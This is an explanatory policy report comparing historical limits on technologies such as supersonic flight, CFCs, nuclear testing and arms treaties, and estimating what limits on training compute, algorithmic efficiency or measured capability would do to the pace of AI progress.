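From the Tri-Motor to the 707, cruising speed rose by about 5% a year, doubling every 15 years. From the 707 to the 747, it rose by less than 1% a year. Ordinary airliners had therefore stopped getting much faster well before 1973. The amount of transport an aircraft provides, shown in the last column, grew by about 13% a year up to 1958 and still grew by about 11% a year from then to 1970, because manufacturers made aircraft bigger instead of faster.

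The top speed of airliners did keep rising for a while. Extending the trend from 1926 to 1958 gives a speed of about 1,230 miles per hour in 1976, and Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, was slightly faster. But a 747 provided twice as much transport per hour as Concorde for about half the price.

Airlines had largely given up on Concorde by the time the ban began. Early in 1973 Pan Am and TWA dropped their options to buy 13 of them. Time's *Pan Am's Concorde Retreat* explains that Concorde would use two to three times as much fuel per passenger as a 747, and that Pan Am thought it might have to charge up to 20% more than a first-class fare to save three hours between New York and Paris. Each Concorde cost $46 million with spares and had at most 128 seats, compared to $25 million for a 747 with 375 seats. Congress had ended funding for an American supersonic airliner two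 years earlier, by 215 votes to 204 in the House and 51 to 46 in the Senate, according to American Heritage's *Why America Has No Concorde* (2000).

The ban may still have contributed to the cancellations that came before it, because airlines expected it. American Heritage lists the expected restriction to ocean routes among the reasons for the cancellations. Ocean routes are a better test of the ban's effect because it did not apply there, and Concorde still lost money on nearly all of them. Only 14 Concordes entered service, all with the state airlines of Britain and France. The Soviet Union flew its own supersonic airliner over land and gave it up as too expensive.

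A more persuasive argument for the ban's importance is that it shrank the market. Aircraft become cheaper to make as manufacturers sell more of them. In the Office of Technology Assessment's example, a technical advance that cuts supersonic fares by 10% raises sales from 100 aircraft to about 175, and the longer production run then brings the total fare cut to 17%. Closing all overland routes would set off the same process in reverse. In *Why hasn't airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, Boom Supersonic argues that the ban mattered. The company hopes to sell supersonic airliners, so it has an interest in this view, but it concedes that Concorde's economics were unworkable.

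The ban may therefore have discouraged a cheaper successor to Concorde, even though it did little to Concorde itself. Fuel would have remained an obstacle. The Office of Technology Assessment expected an advanced supersonic airliner to burn 1.5 to 2 times as much fuel per seat-mile as the jets of 1980, and Boeing abandoned a later design because it could not make the fares affordable. Fuel also explains why ordinary jets have not crept closer to the speed of sound. They now cruise at 480 to 510 knots, 3 to 9% slower than the 707 on the figures in MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn't commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*

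Airliners have not become faster in more than fifty years, a longer standstill than the naval treaty or the gene-splicing pause produced, and no regulator intended it. The Federal Register's *Civil Aircraft Sonic Boom* (1973) states that the rule's purpose was to protect the public from booms. Researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom, so the FAA limited speed instead. The limit therefore applied even to aircraft that made no audible boom.

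### What followed the order to lift the ban

On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land within 180 days and set an interim noise standard, according to PolicyRisk's *US Paves Way for Supersonic Jets to Zoom Over Land Again*. The FAA announced a proposal on 30 June 2026, almost seven months after the deadline. It would replace the speed limit with a limit on the sonic boom, which could add no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot of pressure at the ground.

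The proposal, the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), relies mainly on a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air where airliners cruise, so a shock wave bends upwards as it descends. If the aircraft is slow enough, the wave turns back before it reaches the surface. In still air, the highest Mach number that works is approximately

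$$M_{\max} = \frac{a_{\text{ground}}}{a_{\text{altitude}}} \approx \frac{340}{295} \approx 1.15$$

where *a* is the speed of sound in metres per second. That is about 760 miles per hour, a third faster than the 747 in the table but far slower than Concorde. Boom demonstrated the technique in February 2025. NASA is testing aircraft shaped to make a quieter boom, which might allow higher speeds over land, but the proposed limit would not permit booms louder than 0.11 pounds per square foot, however quiet they seem.

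This rule alone did not allow airlines to start flying supersonic aircraft over the United States. New aircraft also need noise limits for take-off and landing, which the FAA left to a second rule. It planned to propose that rule later in 2026, according to the FAA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026), and expected no manufacturer to apply for certification before then.

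Congress has separately been working to repeal the 1973 ban. The House passed a bill in March 2026 (Office of Rep. Troy Nehls' *House Passes Nehls' Bill to Allow for Supersonic Flight*), and a Senate committee approved it in July. The public comment period on the FAA's proposal closed on 17 August. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reported later that month that the rule was still pending and the ban was still in force.

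## What separates the limits that worked from those that failed?

The American ban on supersonic flight has kept airliners below the speed of sound over land for 53 years. China's ban on Bitcoin mining held down the world's mining capacity for about seven months. The table compares these two limits with twelve others. Evidence counts as strong if the timing of the change, or a comparison with places and products the limit didn't cover, makes other explanations unlikely.

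| Limit | What changed | For how long | Evidence that the limit caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spray-can bans of the 1970s | Total use of CFCs | A delay of about 13 years | Fair, since some firms switched before the bans |
| Montreal Protocol | Total use of CFCs | Since 1989 | Strong for the final phase-out, weaker for the early cuts |
| US exhaust limits | Harm per mile | Since 1968 | Strong |
| Nuclear testing pause of 1958 | Total use (number of tests) | Under three years, then a surge | Strong, but with no lasting effect |
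| 1963 test ban | Harm per test (fallout) | Since 1963 for the three original nuclear signatories | Strong |
| End of nuclear testing | Total use, and perhaps the frontier of warhead design | Since the 1990s | Fair, since tests were already falling |
| DNA synthesis screening | Access | Since 2009 | Weak, since nobody has measured access |
| US export limits on computers | Access | A few years at each level | Weak |
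| China's mining ban | Total use | About seven months worldwide, longer in China | Strong |
| US chip controls | Access and total use in China | Since 2022 | Fair |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Total use (number of battleships) | About 15 years | Fair |
| Gene-splicing pause | Some kinds of experiment | About seven months | Strong, but with no lasting effect |
| US nuclear safety rules | Cost of reactors | Since the 1970s | Fair for cost, weak for the fall in orders |
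| Overland supersonic ban | Total use over land | Since 1973 | Strong over land, weak for airliner speed in general |

Several of the longest-lasting limits let people keep doing what they wanted, but in a cleaner way. Drivers kept their cars, for example, and weapon designers kept testing. Limits that stopped an activity outright often didn't last, because people still wanted to do it. When such a limit did last, demand had usually weakened. CFC users had substitutes by the deadline, nuclear powers had less need for tests after the Cold War, and few airlines wanted supersonic aircraft.

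No row in the table provides strong evidence that a policy slowed a capability frontier. The closest cases are warhead design after 1992 and airliner speed after 1973, but other factors were involved in both. Car engineering, DNA synthesis and computing all kept improving under limits. But few of these limits were meant to slow the frontier, so we can infer little from the table about what a determined attempt to slow one would achieve.

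### Eight conditions and their exceptions

Explanations of why some limits work tend to draw on the same eight conditions. Each has at least one case in its favour and one against it.

| Condition | Supporting case | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers, or a chokepoint | DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs | American firms dominated the market for fast computers, but buyers linked ordinary ones |
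| A quantity outsiders can observe | Aircraft could collect debris from atmospheric nuclear tests | Biologists kept to the gene-splicing pause although nobody inspected laboratories |
| A substitute, or a way to comply that keeps the benefit | Catalytic converters left the rest of the car much the same | The United States stopped nuclear tests three years before its main simulation programme began |
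| Visible harm with a clear cause | The ozone hole revived the threat of regulation | Companies screen DNA orders although IFP knows of no weapon made from synthetic DNA |
| Modest cost beside the harm | Roll-on deodorants cheaply replaced many CFC sprays | The naval treaty saved its members money and still collapsed |
| Leading producers who do not lose to rivals | DuPont expected to profit from CFC substitutes | The American spray-can ban held although American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market |
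| Penalties for outsiders | Montreal members restricted CFC trade with non-members | The 1963 test ban had no such penalties, and its three nuclear signatories have kept to it |
| Rules that can tighten | Governments turned a 50% cut in CFCs into a phase-out within three years | The United States revised its computer limit seven times in ten years, always upwards |

Some of these exceptions are limits that worked without a condition, and others are limits that failed even though the condition was met. A condition with exceptions may still matter in combination with others. Eight conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 256 ways, so fourteen cases are far too few to show which combinations are needed.

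The Montreal Protocol met all eight conditions, but it is a poor test of them, because people often derive such conditions from Montreal's success, and conditions derived that way will fit it. It is more useful to ask how each condition is supposed to work and when it would not.

### When do chokepoints and substitutes help?

A chokepoint works only if buyers cannot get round it. Buyers partly got round the export limits on fast computers by using clusters of ordinary processors, but SMIC has found no full replacement for ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines.

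Substitutes make a limit easier to accept, but they can also leave it with little effect. The outcome depends on whether the harm comes from the method or from the result that users want. Refrigerators and spray deodorants damaged the ozone layer only because of the gas manufacturers used in them, so switching to a different gas, or to none, removed the harm and still kept food cold and armpits dry.

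Nuclear testing caused both kinds of harm. Fallout came from the method, so moving the tests underground greatly reduced it. The other harm, better weapons, was the result governments wanted, and underground tests still helped produce them.

A limit on a capability itself therefore cannot rely on this kind of substitute, because anything that gave users the same capability would defeat the limit. Governments would have to offer something else in return, such as the knowledge that their rivals were also holding back.

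### Harm and cost

Visible harm came before many of the lasting limits. Smog preceded the exhaust limits, and fallout had sickened islanders and fishermen before the test ban. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists a tangible danger (skin cancer), scientific agreement about the cause and reasonable substitutes among the features that made it easier to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer.

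Limits that came before any visible harm were usually brief, like the pause on gene splicing, or cheap, like DNA screening. The chip controls are neither brief nor cheap, but much of their cost falls on China, which had no say in them.

*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2011) uses perceived costs and benefits to explain why the United States joined the Montreal Protocol but rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. On this view, the United States will join a climate treaty only when the balance of costs and benefits looks much better. Daniel Magraw replied that the comparison plays down the differences between ozone depletion and climate change, and that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable.

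Cost estimates can also be badly wrong, as the car industry's warnings about the 1970 exhaust limits were. Firms search harder for cheap methods once a limit forces them to, as they did for CFC substitutes after 1987. Low costs are therefore partly a result of successful limits. Estimates from 1980 suggested that phasing out CFCs would be expensive. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), the economist Scott Barrett argues that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight.

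### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why governments agree to so few limits on weapons when limits save both sides money. The usual answer is that each side fears the other will cheat. But inspectors could catch cheating if governments let them in, so Coe and Vaynman also ask why governments refuse.

Their model has one country that might secretly build a weapon and another that watches it. Leaving out a small adjustment for delay, the first country keeps an agreement if

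$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ge \lambda G - k$$

Here *λ* is the chance that a round of secret work produces the weapon, and *τ* is the chance that the other side detects a round that fails to produce it. *S* is the value the agreement creates, which a cheater stands to lose, *G* is the gain from having the weapon, and *k* is the cost of the work. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

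Suppose a country values the agreement at 10 and the weapon at 30, and spends 0.5 on each round of work to develop the weapon. If each round has a 10% chance of success, the agreement holds as long as the other side would detect at least 17% of unsuccessful rounds. If the chance is 20%, the other side would have to detect at least 44%, so technologies that a country can develop quickly need much closer monitoring.

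Inspections can make cheating easier to detect, but a visit to check for banned missiles may also reveal how to attack the base. If the inspections needed to catch cheating would give the inspecting country too great a military advantage, no agreement is possible. In the model, some agreement would always be possible if inspectors learned only whether a country was complying, however strong the temptation to cheat.

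This helps explain why governments between the world wars limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civil to military production, and only inspectors could have checked what they were making. France insisted on inspections, but Britain resisted them, partly because they would have exposed how little ammunition and equipment it had, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

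Iraq is a more extreme example. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it continued to obstruct inspectors. Most of the obstruction concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly used earlier inspections to contact plotters. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

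Carefully designed inspections can sometimes verify a limit without exposing other secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept the same inspections at home. The 1987 treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles used more limited inspections. At one factory, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

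These cases show that the conflict between openness and security arises often, but not how much it contributed to the failures. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examined account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, and governments had other reasons to keep spending, such as France's wish to keep Germany weak. Observation also does not stop a member from leaving an agreement openly, as Japan did when it gave two years' notice and left the naval treaty.

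Poor relations between rivals seem to hinder limits less than one might expect. The defence publication War on the Rocks concludes from a broad range of cases that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones. For example, the 1963 nuclear test ban came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

### Technologies whose military and civil uses look alike

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) asked which technologies make inspection both necessary and risky. They examined 29 cases drawn from 24 weapon technologies, counting a technology more than once if it had changed enough over time. They classified each case by how easily an observer can tell the technology's military and civilian uses apart, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Wide use makes inspection riskier, because an inspector who examines one product learns about many others.

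| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. Few obstacles to limits. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Many limits, checked by spying or restricted inspections. |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some limits, with close inspection or a narrow scope. | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons. Almost no limits. |

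Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". The only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. They expect AI to fall there too. For such technologies, they suggest limiting what countries do rather than what they possess, although other countries can then respond only after the harm has occurred.

Nuclear technology shows why it matters how widely a technology is used. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so only inspectors can check which it is doing. But countries keep nuclear plants apart from most other military and industrial activity, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's forces. Many countries therefore accepted intrusive inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

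Satellites moved from the easiest group to the hardest. Early ones each had a narrow purpose that intelligence analysts could usually identify, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armed forces and companies were using satellites for many more purposes. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that the Shuttle was not a weapon, but struggled to prove it.

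The two studies disagree about why American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited long-range missiles in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles had become easier to recognise, because by then the Soviet Union kept them in underground silos and launched its spacecraft from open pads. Both changes happened within a few years, so their effects are hard to separate.

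Vaynman and Volpe made their classification harder to bias by covering every weapon technology they could identify. They also left out components such as microprocessors. No arms control agreement limits these, so including them would have made the theory look stronger. Still, there are only five cases, and whether two uses are "hard to tell apart" is a matter of judgement. The finding is good evidence that such technologies are difficult to limit by treaty, but it doesn't show that limiting them is impossible.

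### Treaties that enforce themselves

The American government could impose exhaust limits on carmakers because it could stop them selling cars that failed emissions tests. No authority has similar power over countries, which can refuse to join a treaty or leave it later. An international limit therefore lasts only if each member prefers staying in the treaty to leaving it. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* calls treaties that meet this condition self-enforcing.

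An example with invented numbers shows why they are rare. Suppose 200 countries share a pollution problem. Cutting pollution costs a country $2.5 million and gives every country, including the one that made the cut, a benefit worth $1 million. A country that cuts alone loses $1.5 million, but if all of them cut, each ends up $197.5 million better off.

A treaty with three members can survive. Each member receives $3 million in benefits and pays $2.5 million. If one leaves, the other two would lose money by continuing, so they stop, and the country that left loses its gain as well. A treaty with four members cannot survive. Each member gains $1.5 million, but a country that leaves gains $3 million, because the other three still find it worthwhile to continue. In general, if a cut costs *c* and is worth *b* to each country, the number of members that a treaty can hold is

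$$n = \left\lceil \frac{c}{b} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

Now suppose a cut costs $190.5 million. The treaty can keep 191 members, but even full cooperation would leave each country only $9.5 million better off. Large treaties are therefore stable in this example only when they achieve little. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, finds that even three countries can be too many to sustain cooperation on some problems, though 200 can manage it on others. Cooperation is often hardest to sustain where it would bring the greatest gains, because countries cannot credibly threaten the punishments that would deter others from leaving.

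Limits are easier to maintain between two countries than among many, because each can respond to the other's cheating by breaking the limit too. The 1963 test ban was mainly a bargain between the United States and the Soviet Union, which may be why it lasted without penalties for countries that didn't join.

A penalty for leaving can hold a larger group together. If all 200 countries had joined the treaty with the cheaper cuts, a country would gain $1.5 million by leaving, so it would stay if leaving also meant losing trade worth more than that. But trade restrictions usually hurt the countries that impose them too, and a country thinking of leaving may doubt that the others will carry out the threat.

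The Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade was credible because members had a reason to carry it out. If CFC production had moved to countries outside the treaty, members would have borne the cost of their own cuts for little benefit. Barrett reported in 2008 that they had never needed to restrict trade. When Russia was in danger of breaking the rules, an implicit threat was enough. Experts found that a ban on products made with CFCs but no longer containing them would be impractical, and members never adopted one.

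Barrett's counterexample is the Kyoto Protocol, which capped rich countries' greenhouse-gas emissions for 2008–12. A successful treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require large cuts, all at the same time. Kyoto failed on each count:

- The United States did not join, and China and India joined only because the treaty did not require them to cut emissions.
- Canada's emissions in 2005 were 30% above its target. The penalty for missing a target was a larger cut in the next period, but a country could negotiate a looser target for that period or miss it again.
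- Russia and other formerly communist countries received limits well above their actual emissions.

A trade penalty like the Montreal Protocol's would be much harder to apply to greenhouse gases, because making almost any product releases them and officials would have to estimate the emissions from each imported product. Penalties may also lead countries to demand weaker targets before joining.

The Montreal Protocol also succeeded partly because its members could revise it, and by 1998 they had adjusted or amended it seven times. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) identifies flexibility, equity and accountability as the three principles behind its success. But flexible rules can also be loosened, and whether they are depends largely on who gains from the next revision. Once chemical companies had invested in substitutes for CFCs, tighter CFC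 limits helped them sell more of those substitutes. Computer makers, by contrast, could sell more only if the government raised its export limit, and they supplied much of the information it used to do so.

### How often does restraint work?

Well-known limits are not a representative sample. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, argues that historians and the public tend to overlook technologies that nobody built. Rejected designs get much less attention than dangerous weapons that someone used, and people may assume that the rejected designs would never have worked. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed or gave up a technology, though many still need much more analysis.

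Technologies that were restrained include radioactive dust as a weapon, nuclear-powered aircraft and a 10,000-megaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed. In some cases the restraint was accidental. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

Critics reply that many of these technologies were simply unpromising. The essay attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. But electric cars also had a short range, and their batteries were a serious handicap until lithium-ion designs arrived. Maas accepts that some projects ended because they seemed unworkable or too expensive, but argues that in a few cases people gave up a technology because of its risks, treaty commitments or public pressure.

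We can test these explanations by looking at what others did when they were free to continue. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union put nuclear-powered aircraft into service, although each had a rival to worry about, which suggests that the aircraft had little to offer. Teller's bomb would have been of little use once missiles became accurate. By contrast, several countries built nuclear weapons and kept them, so a country that gave up its programme was giving up something that worked.

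Even a perfect list of successful cases of restraint would not give a success rate, because that also requires the number of failures. Suppose 40 of the 160 candidates are real cases of people holding back a promising technology. If there were 80 serious attempts in total, restraint worked half the time, but if there were 800, it worked 5% of the time. Failed attempts are easy to miss too, since a call for a limit that everyone ignored may leave even less trace than an abandoned design.

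High compliance with treaties does not settle the question either. Barrett notes that countries have an excellent record of keeping the agreements they sign, but they may sign mainly those they would have been happy to follow anyway.

The list of cases is closest to complete for nuclear weapons programmes. Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 programmes that countries undertook or considered. Countries abandoned most of them, which shows that governments can give up a powerful technology, although some of these programmes never got far. But most of these countries gave up a weapon that others already had, and some did so under pressure from the superpowers. Their decisions limited how many countries had nuclear weapons but did little to slow improvements to the most advanced ones.

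## Which trends drive AI, and what would a limit on each do?

Governments that want AI to improve more slowly must choose what to limit. Companies improve their models by increasing training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, and by raising algorithmic efficiency, the performance they get from a given amount of compute. Both depend on spending, which pays for chips, electricity and researchers. One measure of the result is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts.

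The table below gives recent growth rates. The figure for training compute comes from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, as reported in Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026). The chip figures come from two analyses by the research group Epoch AI. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates the total computing power available, and *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) tracks what companies sell each quarter. The range for efficiency comes from Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026). The revenue figures come from *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and leave out Google's Gemini.

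| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of notable models | 5.3 times | 5 months |
| Total computing power of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 to 60 times | 2 to 8 months |
| Revenue of leading AI companies, 2025 | 4.7 times | 5 months |
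| Revenue of leading AI companies, 2026 so far (annualised) | 8 times | 4 months |
| Time horizon, since 2019 | 3.3 times | 7 months |

Revenue is only a rough guide to spending, because AI companies also spend investors' money and rarely publish the cost of a training run. Electricity is another partial guide. The Stanford index found that the power needed for training doubles about once a year. Better chips and longer runs must therefore supply the rest of the growth in compute, a factor of about 2.6 a year, and a cap on electricity would not stop that part.

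Training compute cannot outgrow the supply of chips forever. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing 5.3 times a year while total computing power grew 3.3 times a year, each run's share of the total would rise tenfold in about five years. If the total grew only as fast as recent chip sales, this would take about three years. An evaluator might therefore credit a limit on compute with a slowdown that a chip shortage would have caused anyway.

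Estimates of efficiency vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined each year's public training methods with each year's public data, from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, these are equivalent to a reduction by a factor of about 1.9 a year, which is below the bottom of Barnett's range. But their largest experiments used a ten-millionth of the compute in a run of 10²⁶ operations, and they covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If their result holds at larger scales, restricting research on model designs would not affect most of the gains.

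### What would freezing compute leave?

Compute and efficiency multiply each other, and AI researchers call the product effective compute. Suppose compute quadruples each year and efficiency triples. Effective compute then grows 12-fold each year. The table shows what would happen if a government froze one part of this growth and the others continued. It assumes that chips deliver 1.4 times as many calculations per dollar each year, so compute would keep growing even if spending were frozen.

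| Limit (illustrative figures) | Compute | Efficiency | Effective compute | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 times | 3 times | 12 times | 3.3 months |
| Spending frozen | 1.4 times | 3 times | 4.2 times | 5.8 months |
| Efficiency frozen | 4 times | 1 | 4 times | 6.0 months |
| Compute frozen | 1 | 3 times | 3 times | 7.6 months |

Freezing compute would slow the growth of effective compute but not stop it. A thousandfold increase would take 6.3 years instead of 2.8.

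Efficiency also weakens any fixed threshold. If a result needs 10²⁶ operations now, after *t* years it needs

$$\frac{10^{26}}{3^t}$$

which is a tenth as many after about 2.1 years. A rule that banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations would by then allow a model as good as one that needs 10²⁷ today. To keep the same models out of reach, the government would have to lower the threshold tenfold every 2.1 years. At 60 times a year, the top of Barnett's range, it would have to do so every seven months, and at Patel and Han's rate every 3.6 years. The American limits on computer exports had the opposite problem, since officials kept raising them as ordinary machines got faster.

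Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to be able to halt AI, points out that limits on compute would probably no longer be feasible if this went so far that a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

### Experiments need compute too

The calculation so far assumes that efficiency would keep tripling without any more compute. But researchers find better methods by training models and comparing the results, and some methods work only at large scale. A simple model of this is

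$$\frac{1}{E}\frac{dE}{dt} = \theta\,K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}E^{-\phi}$$

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency *E*. On the right, *K* is the compute available for experiments, *L* is research labour and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *α* sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and *φ* sets how quickly better methods become harder to find.

If *α* is 0.5, as in the model of AI treaties described at the start, quadrupling compute for experiments doubles the pace of progress. If *K* quadruples each year, *L* grows by half each year and *φ* is 0.82, efficiency triples each year. If a government then freezes *K*, the yearly growth in efficiency falls from a factor of 3 to about 2.0 after one year, 1.7 after two and 1.4 after five. The compute needed for a given result then takes four years to fall to a tenth, instead of 2.1 years.

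These numbers are also illustrative, but they show why it matters which compute a rule covers. If a rule capped only the largest training runs, companies could use the spare chips for experiments. This displacement could make efficiency grow faster than it would without the cap.

### When AI does the research

In the formula, *L* can include AI as well as people. If the combined labour of people and AI grew sixfold each year instead of 1.5-fold, efficiency would keep tripling each year even if *K* stopped growing. AI systems doing research need chips to run on, but more efficient methods let the same chips run more of these systems.

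Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes this as a feedback loop. More capable AI adds research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. Suppose that raising efficiency by 1% raises research labour by *λ*%. With compute frozen, progress then speeds up over time if

$$(1-\alpha)\lambda > \phi$$

and slows down otherwise. With the values above, *λ* would have to exceed about 1.6. If AI did all the research, running more copies on the same chips might make *λ* about 1, and it would be higher if each copy also became a better researcher. All three parameters are poorly known, so the calculation cannot tell a government whether freezing compute would be enough.

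The most direct evidence is METR's study of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. They estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

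Other analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. If so, a limit that only returned training compute to its earlier growth rate would not undo the speed-up.

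The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. The same technique may therefore have sped up each company's progress once, at different times. This fits the public scores, but METR also saw internal evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders cannot easily choose between the two explanations.

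Figures on productivity are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, on standard economic assumptions, this means individual researchers are more than twice as productive. But AI may write longer code for the same job, and some of the extra code may have little value.

Davidson thinks a doubling of speed without a shortage of compute rules out the view that research labour is nearly useless without more chips. A shortage could still appear later. Compute grew throughout the period METR studied, so the study did not test what would happen if compute were frozen. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

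### Limits on the result

A government or a group of companies could instead limit what models can do, whatever mix of compute and efficiency produced those capabilities. Unlike a compute threshold, such a limit would not weaken as methods improve, but it would require a reliable measure of capability.

One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training:

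$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the text, and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave the correct token at position *i*. A perfect model would have a loss of zero. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a loss of ln 8, or about 2.1. Its perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, is 8.

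In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss and proposed that developers use this measure for shared safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analysed the figures, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI code that the company had kept out of their training. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it.

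A steep fall in loss over a few months need not continue. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a large stock of compute at once. That unused research and compute would be an overhang, and loss would fall more slowly once OpenAI had used it up. The measurement may also be imperfect. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the test data were limited and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, which can affect the scores.

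Loss also does not capture much of what makes a model capable. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar scores. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training, so a limit on loss adopted in 2023 would have done little to slow it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

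The time horizon does reflect later training. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each of more than a hundred software tasks takes a skilled person, then fits a curve to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. A model's horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%, which was about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. But in May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities needed for AI research were getting harder to measure.

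The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's data are therefore better suited to judging whether a policy changed the trend than to enforcing a time horizon limit of, say, 40 hours.

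Horizons may be much shorter on real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long as figures from inside OpenAI and Google, all at an 80% success rate. METR warns that its own tasks are cleaner than most paid work. A limit based on those tasks could stop a model long before it could do equally long tasks in a company.

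### What can a regulator see?

Chips are the easiest of these quantities to observe because a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones and most of the computing power sits in large data centres. Epoch AI estimates from public information that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

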